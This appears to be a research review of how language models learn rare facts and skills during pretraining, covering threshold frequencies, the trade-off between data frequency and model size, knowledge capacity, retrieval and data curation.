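|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64 billion | about 400 | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 32 billion | about 400 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 16 billion | about 400 | 87% |

The model was trained on the biographies equally often in all three runs, but the amount of web text mixed in with them differed. The model learned most of the biographies in one run and none in another.

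The failure cannot be due to a lack of total capacity in the model. The five facts about each person contain about 46 bits of information, so storing them for 320,000 people takes about 15 million bits. By a common estimate of two bits per parameter, a 70M-parameter model can store about 140 million bits.

### The threshold frequency and the exchange rate

Gu and colleagues compare a model to someone packing a knapsack. The best way to fill a bag of limited size is to take whatever has the most value for the space it occupies. For a model, value means a reduction in the average loss, which is a weighted sum over the two kinds of text:

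average loss = (1 − r) × (loss on web text) + r × (loss on biographies)

Suppose the loss on web text follows the usual scaling law, C + A/M^α, where M is the model's capacity. One more unit of capacity used for web text then lowers that loss by about αA/M^(α+1). This gain shrinks as M grows, because a larger model has already learned the most useful patterns.

The biographies offer a different return. If each fact makes up a fraction p of the biography data, a unit of capacity spent on storing facts lowers the average loss by r × p. The last fact is worth as much as the first, since they all appear equally often. The model should therefore start storing facts when

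r × p > (1 − r) × αA/M^(α+1)

The left side is the frequency of a single fact in the whole training mixture. When the mixing ratio is small, 1 − r is close to 1, which gives the threshold frequency:

f ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

Below this frequency, a model of capacity M does best by not learning the fact. The derivation also explains why recall jumps. As a model grows, the value of extra capacity for web text declines smoothly, and it falls below the value of every biography at the same point. Real datasets contain facts of varying frequency and difficulty, which would cross their thresholds at different model sizes. Gu and colleagues accept that the jump may be hard to see in such data, even if each fact still has its own threshold.

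To measure the exponent, the researchers divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups and made some groups much more frequent than others. The biographies made up 1% of the training data. Going from the most common group to the rarest, a model's threshold was the frequency of the first group on which it recalled less than 80%. This threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power 1.152. The loss on web text gave α ≈ 0.283, so the theory predicts an exponent of about 1.283.

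With an exponent of 1.152, a model ten times smaller must be shown each fact about 14 times as often (10^1.152) to match the larger one.

| Size of the smaller model | Extra frequency needed (measured exponent) | Extra frequency needed (predicted exponent) |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 2.2 times | 2.4 times |
| One tenth | 14 times | 19 times |
| One hundredth | 200 times | 370 times |

Showing a model a fact ten times as often helps about as much as making the model seven times larger. For a handful of facts, showing them more often is the more efficient choice. A fact that makes up 0.0001% of the data would still make up only 0.0014% after a 14-fold increase, and the smaller model takes about a tenth as much compute to train on the same number of tokens.

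The rate is much less certain outside these experiments. Gu and colleagues tested published models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people and things with Wikipedia pages. They could not count how often each fact appeared in the training data, so they used page views as a stand-in. Larger models could again answer questions about less popular subjects. The relation was roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes, but its slope differed between families. They also fitted a line through 30 models and used it to estimate the size of OpenAI's GPT-4 from its answers. The estimate was 514 billion parameters, with a 95% interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion. That 40-fold range is too wide for a developer to work out how much extra data would make up for a smaller model.

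### Raising the frequency within a fixed share

The obvious way to raise a fact's frequency is upsampling, which means repeating a dataset so that it makes up a larger share of the training data. When Gu and colleagues trained the 410M model with biographies as 30% of the training data, its average score on five general benchmarks was 2.1 percentage points lower than with web text alone, and it still recalled almost none of the 1.28 million biographies. They then tried two methods that don't change the biographies' share of the training data.

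The first is to discard some of the data. If biographies still make up 20% of the tokens but cover half as many people, each person appears twice as often. The scores below cover all 1.28 million biographies, including the discarded ones.

| Biographies kept | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4% |
| 62.5% | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | 39.8% |
| 50% | 37.5% |
| 25% | 23.5% |

With a quarter of the biographies, the model learned nearly everything it was shown. It did best with 56.25% of them. With slightly more, each biography appeared too rarely and recall collapsed.

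The second method is to restate each fact in fewer words, so that the same share of training has room for more repetitions. To test this, the researchers continued training a partly trained 410M model on the opening paragraphs of 275,000 Wikipedia biographies, with ten paraphrases of each. They added short tagged lines containing only a name, a birth date and an occupation. When these lines amounted to 10% of the original dataset's tokens, each fact's frequency roughly doubled and the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, the frequency tripled and the model learned 20 times as many. On the same Wikipedia data, discarding half of the biographies produced a fourfold gain.

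A threshold would produce gains this far out of proportion to the change in frequency, and the gains would be smaller for facts well above or below it. The short lines also kept only the biographical details that the evaluation relied on, so a developer who wanted the model to know about a person's career would have to write different lines.

Learning the extra Wikipedia facts barely affected general benchmark scores. The average fell by 1.6 to 1.8 points whether or not the mixture included the short lines. Keeping half of the invented biographies raised the loss on web text from 2.668 to 2.688, apparently because they took up space in the model. But the model that kept 62.5% had the same higher loss and recalled almost nothing, so some of the increase must have another cause.

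### Simple skills have thresholds too

A fact can only be memorised, so these results might not apply to tasks that require a general rule. Gu and colleagues therefore tested whether models could learn to calculate the slope of a line through two points. They took OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, and replaced every document containing the word "slope" with worked examples using whole-number coordinates from 0 to 99. They then mixed the modified collection with web text in different ratios.

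Accuracy stayed low and then rose suddenly, both as the models grew and as the ratio increased. A typical run contained fewer than 3.5 million of the 99 million possible problems of this kind, yet the model reached 60% accuracy on problems drawn from the full range. It must have learned a procedure that works on new numbers.

In a second test, the models had to find the largest of 30 numbers between 0 and 99. A 70M model got 60% right after training on fewer than 3,500 different examples, repeated many times. There are 10^60 possible lists, so the model could not have memorised the answers, but it could have learned a shortcut. The largest number in a random list is 97, 98 or 99 about 60% of the time, so a model could get the same score by checking only for those three numbers. The slope task is better evidence that a real procedure can have a threshold frequency. Both tasks are far simpler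 than writing software or planning an experiment, which combine many skills that each might have a threshold.

### Limited capacity or interference?

Like the ranking rule of Huang and colleagues, the knapsack account describes the best solution available to a fully trained model and leaves out how training reaches it. In the two-task example, a network of width N learns the rare task's first feature only if the task's share is above 1/(N² + 1), so doubling the width from 4 to 8 lowers the threshold from 1/17 to 1/65. In wide networks the threshold falls as 1/N². This matches the threshold formula with α = 1, the right value here because the loss left on the common task falls roughly as 1/N.

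Interference gives timing a role that it lacks in the knapsack account. If capacity were the only constraint, a task with a given share of the data would be equally easy to learn however its examples were spaced. Huang and colleagues found that long gaps between bursts made learning harder, especially in small models. The closest Gu and colleagues came to testing this was changing the batch size. Doubling it puts twice as many biographies into each update and halves the number of updates. Recall barely changed, though smaller batches did slightly better. This doesn't rule out forgetting, because changing the batch size didn't change the amount of web text between two appearances of the same person. At a ratio of 0.2, each person came back about once every 150 updates.

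The time the 70M model needed to learn the biographies is consistent with either a capacity limit or forgetting. As the ratio r fell to about 0.4, training time grew in proportion to 1/r. Below that it grew much faster, and at 0.25 it was more than twice the value extrapolated from an exponential fit to the higher ratios. A capacity limit implies that the time becomes infinite at the threshold, but forgetting that compounds over longer gaps would also make it rise steeply.

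Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Octen-WebGR*, found a case in which forgetting seems to matter more. They trained language models to act as a search index that takes a query and produces a code for the page the user wants. With up to 32 million pages, whether a model remembered a query-page pair depended on how often and how late in training it had seen the pair, not on how many other pairs it had to store. However, these models trained only on search data, so they did not have to divide their capacity between a small dataset and a vast amount of ordinary text.

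A model that has reached its capacity limit can learn a rare task only if the task appears more often in training or the model is made larger. If interference is preventing the model from learning the task, a better ordering of the same examples might be enough.

### Direct comparisons of frequency and size

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (Baek, Maini and colleagues, 2026) compares raising a task's frequency with enlarging the model in three real domains: chemistry, mathematical proofs and music in written notation. It came out two months before the paper by Huang and colleagues, who did not test on natural tasks whether raising frequency is more efficient. Baek, Maini and colleagues work at DatologyAI, a company that curates training data, so they have a commercial interest in showing that data can replace model size.

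Researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, up to 5% of which came from a 300-million-token dataset for one domain, repeated up to 33 times. They compared it with models of 1 billion and 3 billion parameters trained only on general text at this stage. All the models were then trained further (fine-tuned) on the domain dataset alone. On proofs, the small model that had trained on domain data early beat the larger general model, closing 133% of the gap between the two general models. It closed 81% of the gap on music and 23% on chemistry.

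These percentages depend on how much the larger model gained from its size. Early exposure lowered the 1B model's loss by 1.5% on proofs, 2.0% on music and 0.8% on chemistry. Combined with the earlier percentages, these figures suggest that tripling the parameters lowered the loss by only about 1% on proofs, compared with 2.5% on music and 3.5% on chemistry. The small gain from size on proofs is part of the reason repetition did better there. The 3B model also had twice as many layers as the 1B model, whereas the analysis by Huang and colleagues concerns width rather than depth.

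Baek and colleagues also found that larger models gained more from early exposure to the music data, so a developer with enough money would do best to combine the extra data with a larger model. Showing a small model the data more often lets it match a large one that did not get the same exposure, but this does not make size unnecessary.

Xu and colleagues compared repetition with size more directly. They found that repetition stored particular associations with less compute, but only size improved accuracy on new wording. A 0.6B model trained 16 times on each pair of query and page scored 67.4%, while a 14B model trained twice on each pair scored 64.3% and used about four times as much compute. On queries that had not appeared in training, more repetition lowered the 0.6B model's accuracy from 17.9% to 14.5%, while the 14B model reached 22.1%.

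A third comparison used variety instead of repetition. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite six million Wikipedia articles in many forms, including paraphrases, questions and links to related facts. They then trained an 8B model on the resulting trillion tokens, mixed with ordinary text.

| Model | SimpleQA (obscure facts) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
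|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, before the extra training | 7.3 | 29.0 | 64.3 |
| The same model, after it | 23.5 | 31.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 405B | 17.1 | 41.5 | 82.7 |

The small model overtook one 50 times its size on the obscure facts but stayed well behind it on the two broader tests. The extra training also required a lot of computation, at eight trillion tokens including repeats.

### What more frequent examples cannot do

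Shares of the training data have to add up to 100%, so a developer can make some tasks more frequent only by making others less frequent. In the earlier example of 1,000 tasks with Zipf frequencies, ten tasks near the 500th place together supply about 0.27% of the examples. Making them 14 times as frequent would take up 3.7% of the training data, which is feasible. The 900 least common tasks supply 31%, and raising all of them by the same factor would take more than four times the whole training set. If the exchange rate between frequency and model size holds, a model ten times larger would lower the threshold for all of them.

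The developer also has to know which tasks to favour and have examples of them. Gu and colleagues knew they would ask about birth dates, and Lin and colleagues knew they would ask about subjects covered by Wikipedia. Developers can't write extra examples for a task they haven't thought of, whereas a larger model learns tasks that no one chose.

Repetition also eventually stops helping when there are too few distinct examples. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned an 8B model on the Wikipedia pages behind a set of obscure questions. Repeating the pages raised its score from 7% to 16%, while training on varied rewrites of them raised it to 66%. Baek and colleagues found that early repetition of music datasets of 3 million or 30 million tokens helped in short training runs but helped less in longer ones, and sometimes did harm. With a dataset of 300 million tokens, making music 10% of the training data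 worked best in runs of up to 30 billion tokens. By about 50 billion tokens, after about 17 passes through the music data, that model had begun to overfit, fitting the repeated examples more closely while getting worse at new ones.

There is also a lower limit on useful repetition. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) reports that models rarely learned planted facts they had seen eight times or fewer, and that recall rose mostly between about 10 and 100 exposures. The study mainly concerns training with four-bit numbers, which reduces the computing resources each operation needs. On natural text, models trained this way needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall. Validation loss could not reveal this extra difficulty because the usual validation text contained none of the planted facts.

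### Small trial models can mislead

Developers often choose a data mixture by training small models on several candidates, then training the full-sized model on the one that works best. Thresholds make this method risky. Gu and colleagues' 70M model gained nothing from biographies at a ratio of 0.2, so a developer who relied on that result would drop the biographies, even though larger models trained on the same kind of mixture recalled most of the facts.

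The best mixture seems to change with model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) finds that the best share of knowledge-rich text grows as models get larger, while the best shares of maths and code shrink. This can be consistent with the exchange rate, under which smaller models need facts more often. A small model needs to see a fact often to learn it at all, but if the aim is a good average score, its limited capacity may be better used for something else.

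*Olmix* (2026) offers more reassuring evidence. It compared trial models with 1B-parameter models trained on the same mixtures. The mixture rankings from trial models with at least 15 million parameters nearly matched those from the 1B models, with a rank correlation of about 0.89, where 1 means identical rankings. For trial models with 1 million parameters, the correlation was only 0.73. However, these rankings used average performance, which barely reflects rare tasks.

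Some reversals come from the training settings. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) ranked 23 data recipes with a 125M model and a carefully tuned 1B model. The orders differed greatly when the small model used a standard learning rate, but the rank correlation rose above 0.95 when its learning rate was at least 30 times lower. They argue that large updates add side effects that vary between datasets, while very small updates mainly reflect how well a dataset's gradient matches the goal. However, this ranking is also based on average loss.

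The best number of repeats for a small model can also be wrong for a larger one. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, gave a 100-million-token dataset 80% of the training tokens and varied the number of passes through it. On mathematical text, 16 passes beat eight for a 50M model, but eight beat 16 for a 520M model by about 0.5 in loss and needed half as much training. Using the number that worked best for the 80M model raised the 520M model's loss by 0.85 on medical text and 2.49 on legal text. Wang and Kanamori propose tracking how the results change across several small sizes, then testing only the three most promising numbers on the large model. On both the medical and the legal text, those three included the best of the seven numbers they tried, and they estimate that the method would have cut computation by about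 two thirds.

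## Do rare facts need more parameters than rare skills?

A model has to store an arbitrary fact, such as the year a village was founded, because it cannot work it out from anything else. A skill can take far less space than a list of its answers. Modular addition, one of the tasks that Huang and colleagues planted in OLMo's training data, has 10,000 possible questions with 100 possible answers each. Storing every answer separately would take 10,000 × log2(100), or about 66,000 bits. A model that has learned the rule needs only the order of the 100 tokens, which takes about 525 bits, and a procedure for adding. With 1,000 tokens, the list of answers would take 150 times as many bits, but the order only 16 times as many.

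If facts and skills differ this much in general, a small model could have the skills of a large one and look up the facts it lacks. But a small model doesn't always learn a skill that it has room for. The small OLMo models stopped improving on the comparison task when it was rare, although the rule needs very little storage.

### How much a parameter can store

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured how many bits of knowledge a model can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li used biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Gu and colleagues also used invented biographies, but Allen-Zhu and Li mixed in no other text in their main experiments. Each person's details were random, so the researchers knew how much information the details contained. A birth city chosen from 200 takes log2(200), or 7.6 bits, and a birth date chosen from 67,200 takes 16 bits. Each person's details come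 to about 48 bits, plus a few more for the name.

The researchers then calculated the smallest number of bits that could account for each model's accuracy. This number includes partial knowledge, so a model that has narrowed a birth city down from 200 possibilities to two has learned 6.6 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify it. The researchers divided each model's total bits by its parameter count to get its capacity per parameter.

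Models of many widths and depths stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 1 billion parameters holds 2 billion bits, or 250 megabytes, enough for about 40 million of the invented people. With 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to about one bit per parameter. Storing each trained parameter in eight bits did not reduce the two-bit capacity, but storing it in four bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

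Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. The estimate is rough because it assumes that those 20.5 billion words contain less than 0.7 bits of knowledge each.

Models trained on ordinary text also store far less than their capacity. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk data, the models stored 20 times less of the useful knowledge, even though they saw each useful fact 100 times. With 1,000 exposures, they stored only 1.3 times less. A model can therefore lack a rare fact either because its storage is full or because the fact fell below the threshold frequency. Adding a special token to the start of every useful passage reduced the 20-fold loss to twofold without extra parameters.

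### Recalling real facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested how the recall of real facts depends on their frequency in the training data. For each quiz question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. BLOOM 176B answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The researchers also retrained a 4.8B-parameter model without the documents relevant to some of the questions. Its accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had lost many documents, which is good evidence that those documents had caused the higher accuracy.

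On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of BLOOM's size. Extending the line, Kandpal and colleagues calculated that matching people or a strong question-answering system would take more than 10^18 parameters, over five million times as many as BLOOM 176B has. (Their introduction gives a figure of 10^15, which is still thousands of times larger.)

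No developer has come near either number, but models now recall many more rare facts. BLOOM's line describes one family of models trained on one dataset, and training a model on a fact more often can raise its recall well above such a line. For example, the 8B model that Lin and colleagues trained on rewritten Wikipedia articles beat a 405B model on obscure questions. The finding that recall of rare facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size has held up.

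Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found the same pattern when they asked 38 models for ten academic references on each of 24 topics. An automated system checked whether each of the 8,913 references existed and had the correct details, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. Smith and colleagues combined the two into a quality score from 0 to 1, then fitted a formula to the results for 16 dense models:

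quality = σ(1.48 log10 P + 0.46 log10 S − 5.19)

P is the parameter count in billions, S is the number of academic works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) keeps the score between 0 and 1. The formula accounts for 60% of the variation in quality. It gives these scores for the most and least common topics in the study:

| Model size | Climate change (about 1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
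|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70B | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405B | 0.81 | 0.35 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on the first topic and 0.43 on the second. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second would take about 50 trillion parameters, although their published coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures extrapolate the curve far beyond the models tested.

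According to the formula, making a model ten times larger has the same effect as choosing a topic with about 1,650 times as many publications. Gu and colleagues measured a much lower exchange rate, 14-fold, but they counted how often each fact appeared, not how many publications a topic had. New publications on a topic mostly add references to remember instead of repeating old ones.

The references show more directly how well each model recalls lesser-known papers. The median real paper that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405B version. Qwen3 8B invented many of its references and used the surname Smith in references on all 24 topics. One of the researchers co-founded the company behind the reference checker, but the others tested the checker against human judgements and found 94% agreement.

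In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to infer a model's size from the obscure facts it recalled. The 1,400 questions cover subjects such as the founding years of museums and the work of little-known computer scientists. Li sorted them into seven levels of difficulty according to which of six models of increasing size, starting at 0.5 billion parameters, answered them correctly. A question belongs to the fifth level, for example, if a model with a trillion parameters answered it correctly and one with 235 billion did not. Across 93 open models, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the average score.

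Some of this relationship is built into the test, because Li dropped questions that a smaller model in the series got right and a larger one got wrong. Still, when Li left an open model out of the fit, the line typically predicted its size to within a factor of 1.5.

The estimates for closed models are much less reliable. Li first put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) found in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* that Li's code had replaced negative scores with zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or wrong. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised paper gives 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

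For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted recall better than active parameters did. Allen-Zhu and Li had found something similar in controlled experiments. A dense model had only 1.3 times the capacity of a 32-expert model of the same total size, even though the 32-expert model used just 8.8% of its parameters at a time. Sturb and LawrenceC caution that the gap in Li's data is partly due to how little the models' active parameter counts varied.

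### Newer models of the same size

In the two years to early 2025, small models improved quickly on tests of reasoning, coding and general knowledge. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) measured this as capability density, which is the size of the reference model that would match a model's score, divided by the model's actual size. A 4B model that performs as well as a 12B reference model has a density of 3. Among 29 open models tested on five benchmarks, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-2.4B came out four months after Mistral 7B and matched it with about a third of the parameters. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* reports that a later version of the study covered 51 models released up to April 2025 and found a doubling time of 3.5 months. That is about an 11-fold increase per year.

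Li tested whether recall of obscure facts had improved in the same way. Using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li estimated how much scores rose per month among models of equal size. If the densing law applied to these facts, the gain would be about 1.3 percentage points a month. The measured gain was 0.13 points, which is not statistically different from zero. Scores on other tests, as reported by the models' developers, improved at very different rates:

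| Test | What it mainly measures | Gain per month at equal size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Hard scientific reasoning | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning with academic knowledge | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 0.03 |

The last row is based on only ten models. Li's own result is more robust. When Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis on the original version of the data, allowing for differences between developers and model families, the gain was always within 0.4 points a month of zero.

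A small improvement is still possible. At the upper end of Li's 95% interval, a model would recall as many facts as one about 1.8 times its size released a year earlier. Refusals may also hide some progress, because the test counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions at the fifth level, compared with 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both are closed models and not part of the analysis over time, but newer open models may also decline more often.

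Li explains the flat trend by arguing that facts cannot be compressed, so better training cannot fit more of them into the same parameters. That would follow if the models already stored as many facts as they could, which nobody has shown. Gu and colleagues' 70M model had more than enough capacity for the biographies it failed to learn. Smith and colleagues found that models with the same parameter count but different training differed by up to 0.23 in quality. The trend may instead be flat because developers used their improvements in data and training for reasoning and code, which matter more to customers than rare facts such as the founding years of museums.

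The densing law also has weaknesses. Sturb and LawrenceC criticise Xiao and colleagues for calibrating density with small in-house models. The largest had 0.8 billion parameters, so the comparison with bigger models relies on a fitted curve. The method also assumes that the reference model trains on 1 trillion tokens. If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion, as Meta did with Llama 3, the method counts the benefit of the additional data as extra effective parameters. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the rise in density to larger and better datasets. They also develop the MiniCPM models, which are among the densest in the study.

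Test questions may also have leaked into the training data, as Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. *The Contamination Paradox* describes evidence that leaked questions can raise scores, but also cites Bordt and colleagues' finding that they had little effect on models trained for a very long time. Since many of the densest models had long training runs, leaks may explain less of the trend than they first seem to.

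The larger problem is that popular benchmarks don't test rare skills. Developers know that customers and reviewers will look at a model's coding and maths scores, so they include plenty of both in its training data. The densing law is therefore good evidence that a small model can hold skills its developer trains it for, but not that it would learn skills that appear in only a few scattered documents.

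### Looking facts up

A model can retrieve rare facts instead of storing them in its parameters. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents for passages related to the user's question, then adds the best matches to the text the model reads before answering. Facts kept in the documents take up no parameters, and the developer can update them without retraining the model. Some architectures build a lookup table into the model for a similar purpose.

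Kandpal and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-Neo models a 300-word Wikipedia passage that contained the answer. Accuracy increased most on rare facts, enough that the models did better on them than on common ones. People also do better on rare facts, probably because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simpler. The models also improved when a basic search program chose three paragraphs for them, although the program was slightly worse at finding the right text for rare subjects.

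Smith and colleagues recommend retrieval for topics too rare for a model to recall. This makes sense because a search costs far less than adding tens of trillions of parameters. Extra reasoning is a poor substitute. Li tested 30 models with and without a "thinking" mode, in which the model works through a problem before answering. Scores rose by an average of 2.3 points with thinking on, but the benefit disappeared on the hardest questions.

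Retrieval works best when the question makes clear what to look up. If a user asks when a bridge opened, the name of the bridge is enough for a search. But suppose a doctor asks a model to summarise a patient's notes, and two of the medicines listed interact in a rare and dangerous way. The request doesn't mention the interaction, so a model that has never learned of it may not search for it, and a system that searches automatically may return pages about each medicine separately.

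Recognising a gap in its knowledge would help a model decide when to search. When GPT-4.1 failed to answer Li's hardest questions correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 98% of the time instead of saying that it didn't know. Some of the smaller GPT-5 models gave a wrong answer in only 3 to 4% of such cases. However, these were direct questions, and a model that admits it doesn't know an answer may still miss a danger that nobody has asked about.

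A retrieved document may also fail to supply a skill. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James et al., 2025) tested small models on rare words by swapping words between two sentences, which produced errors such as a cat sailing on the sea or someone who "couldn't sleeping". The models had to assign a higher probability to the correct versions. A simple method resembling retrieval improved almost all the models' scores on word meaning but not on grammar. An example sentence can show that a word refers to an animal, but choosing its correct form depends on a general rule.

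These models had only about 150 million parameters and trained on 100 million words or fewer. Much larger models can follow written instructions for procedures they have not practised, but they still need to be able to carry out each step. Some skills, such as judging whether a proof is heading in a promising direction, are also hard to write down.

### Where facts and skills overlap

Many facts are partly predictable. Li notes that a founding year chosen from 500 plausible years contains about nine bits of information, far fewer than an arbitrary 32-bit number. A model that could infer the right century from other details would need to store fewer than seven bits. Better general understanding can therefore reduce how much a model must store for a fact, and only the part it can't infer is "incompressible".

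General skills may also make rare facts easier to learn. Algayres and colleagues compared models of similar size trained on 10 million and 100 million words. When a word appeared equally often in both datasets, the models trained on the larger one learned it better, even though it made up only a tenth as large a share of the text. Gu and colleagues found the opposite when they diluted their biographies with web pages. The results probably differ because the web pages contained nothing about the invented people, while the extra text in the word experiment helped the models learn more about the language surrounding each rare word.

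The same tests suggest that rarity affects a model's use of rules less than its knowledge of individual meanings. Among models trained on 10 million words, accuracy was lower on rare words than on common ones by 32 percentage points in tests of meaning, 20 points in choosing the right form of a word and 13 points in grammatical agreement. A model can apply an agreement rule learned from common nouns to a noun it has seen once, but it has to learn that noun's meaning separately.

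Most useful skills also depend on stored facts. A programmer needs to know what hundreds of library functions do, and a doctor needs to know which diseases cause which symptoms. A small model can reason as well as a large one on such tasks and still fail because it lacks a fact. Retrieval can supply the fact if the model identifies what is missing.

Skills, like facts, may have a long tail. Smith and colleagues cite an estimate by Michaud and colleagues of how often a Pythia model used each of the small units of knowledge and ability it had learned. The model used the most common unit about 17 times as often as the tenth most common, which is almost the same rate of decline that Smith and colleagues measured for academic concepts. A small model may have room for any one rare skill, but thousands of unrelated skills would each take up some of its parameters, and the model would have to learn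 each from few examples.

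## How much does better data buy, and does it reach rare tasks?

Developers usually curate the whole training set rather than raise the frequency of a single task. They select, clean, rewrite or generate text so that the model learns more from each token. This has made small models much better on common benchmarks. But curation that raises the average score can also make rare tasks less frequent in the training data.

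### How curation changes a task's frequency

Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers first filter it with simple rules, such as dropping pages that repeat the same lines, and then often use a quality classifier. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The developer picks a small reference collection of good text, such as Wikipedia. A program converts each document into a list of numbers representing its content, and a simple classifier learns to tell reference documents from ordinary web pages. The classifier then scores every page from 0 to 1, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring ones.

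An ideal classifier's score would depend only on how much more common a kind of document is in the reference collection than on the web:

score = r/(1 + r), where r = frequency in the reference collection ÷ frequency on the web

Rarity alone does not lower this score. A subject that makes up 0.01% of both collections scores 0.5, the same as one that makes up 10% of both. But a small reference collection leaves out most rare subjects, so r is close to zero for them. Pages on those subjects pass only if they resemble the reference text in some other way, such as style.

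Filtering changes a task's frequency as follows:

new frequency = old frequency × (share of the task's text kept ÷ share of all text kept)

If a filter keeps 10% of all text and 30% of the pages on a subject, the subject becomes three times as frequent in the training data. If it keeps only 2% of those pages, the subject becomes a fifth as frequent as before, and the model loses 98% of the distinct examples.

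Deduplication removes exact or near copies of the same text. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* that this mainly reduces the most common material. In their data, removing exact copies left 83% of the text, so a passage that had appeared only once made up 1.2 times as large a share as before. A rare fact can still become less frequent if its few appearances were all copies of one page.

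Rewriting means having a language model paraphrase existing documents or turn them into questions and answers. If developers rewrite every document equally often, each task keeps its share of the data, and the model trained on the data sees more wordings of each task. In practice, developers rewrite some documents more often than others. The developers of Nemotron-CC, a large public dataset, rewrote the best pages in five styles and the worst pages once, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). Developers can also have a model write new documents from scratch, and then how often each task appears depends on what that model tends to write about.

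### A twelvefold gain on average scores

An experiment published in September 2026 compared the gains from data with the gains from model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers chose a public dataset and a published training recipe, which covers the architecture, the method of updating the parameters and settings such as the learning rate. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens of pages linked on Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which was selected from a much larger crawl by a classifier trained to predict which text improves a model.

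The researchers trained every combination of recipe and dataset with 3.16 × 10^18 operations. They also measured how scores rose with compute at five budgets up to 10^19 operations, looking for the best balance between parameters and tokens at each budget. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

At 10^19 operations, the newest dataset cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0 compared with the 2019 dataset, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Adding a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores, so the two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. But the newest data and recipe together cut compute by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, whereas multiplying the two separate savings would give 44.

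The largest of these budgets, 10^19 operations, is tiny. By Chinchilla's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, it would train a 290-million-parameter model on 5.8 billion tokens. The researchers think that the gains from better data may shrink at scale, because a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one can absorb both poor and good text. Some improvements in model design, including those that keep long training runs stable, also show their value only at scale. Different datasets would probably have scored best on tests of coding or problem-solving.

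### How much recent progress comes from data?

Epoch AI collected estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls, which ranged from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300 a year. The author's best guess is a factor of 10, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. The rate is hard to measure because developers often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks become too easy before they can be used to track a long trend. Some estimates also use statistical models that treat all developers as equally efficient at any given time. Dropping that assumption could make one of the estimates up to nine times lower.

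If efficiency improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, although their designs are not very different. Epoch AI credits Beren Millidge with the best argument that data explains most of the gap, which would mean that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from data. Developers have moved from barely processed web pages to filtered and synthetic text that closely matches the tasks they want models to do. They also spend heavily on data, and Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of over $1 billion.

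Alibaba's Qwen3 is a good illustration because it performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having a very similar architecture. But Qwen3 also trained on much more text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data quality. The September 2026 experiment is a fairer test and supports the argument, but the gain it found, 1.57 times a year, is far below 10. Some of the estimates that Epoch AI collected exclude models trained on synthetic text and still show rapid progress, so architecture gains that grow with scale may explain part of that progress.

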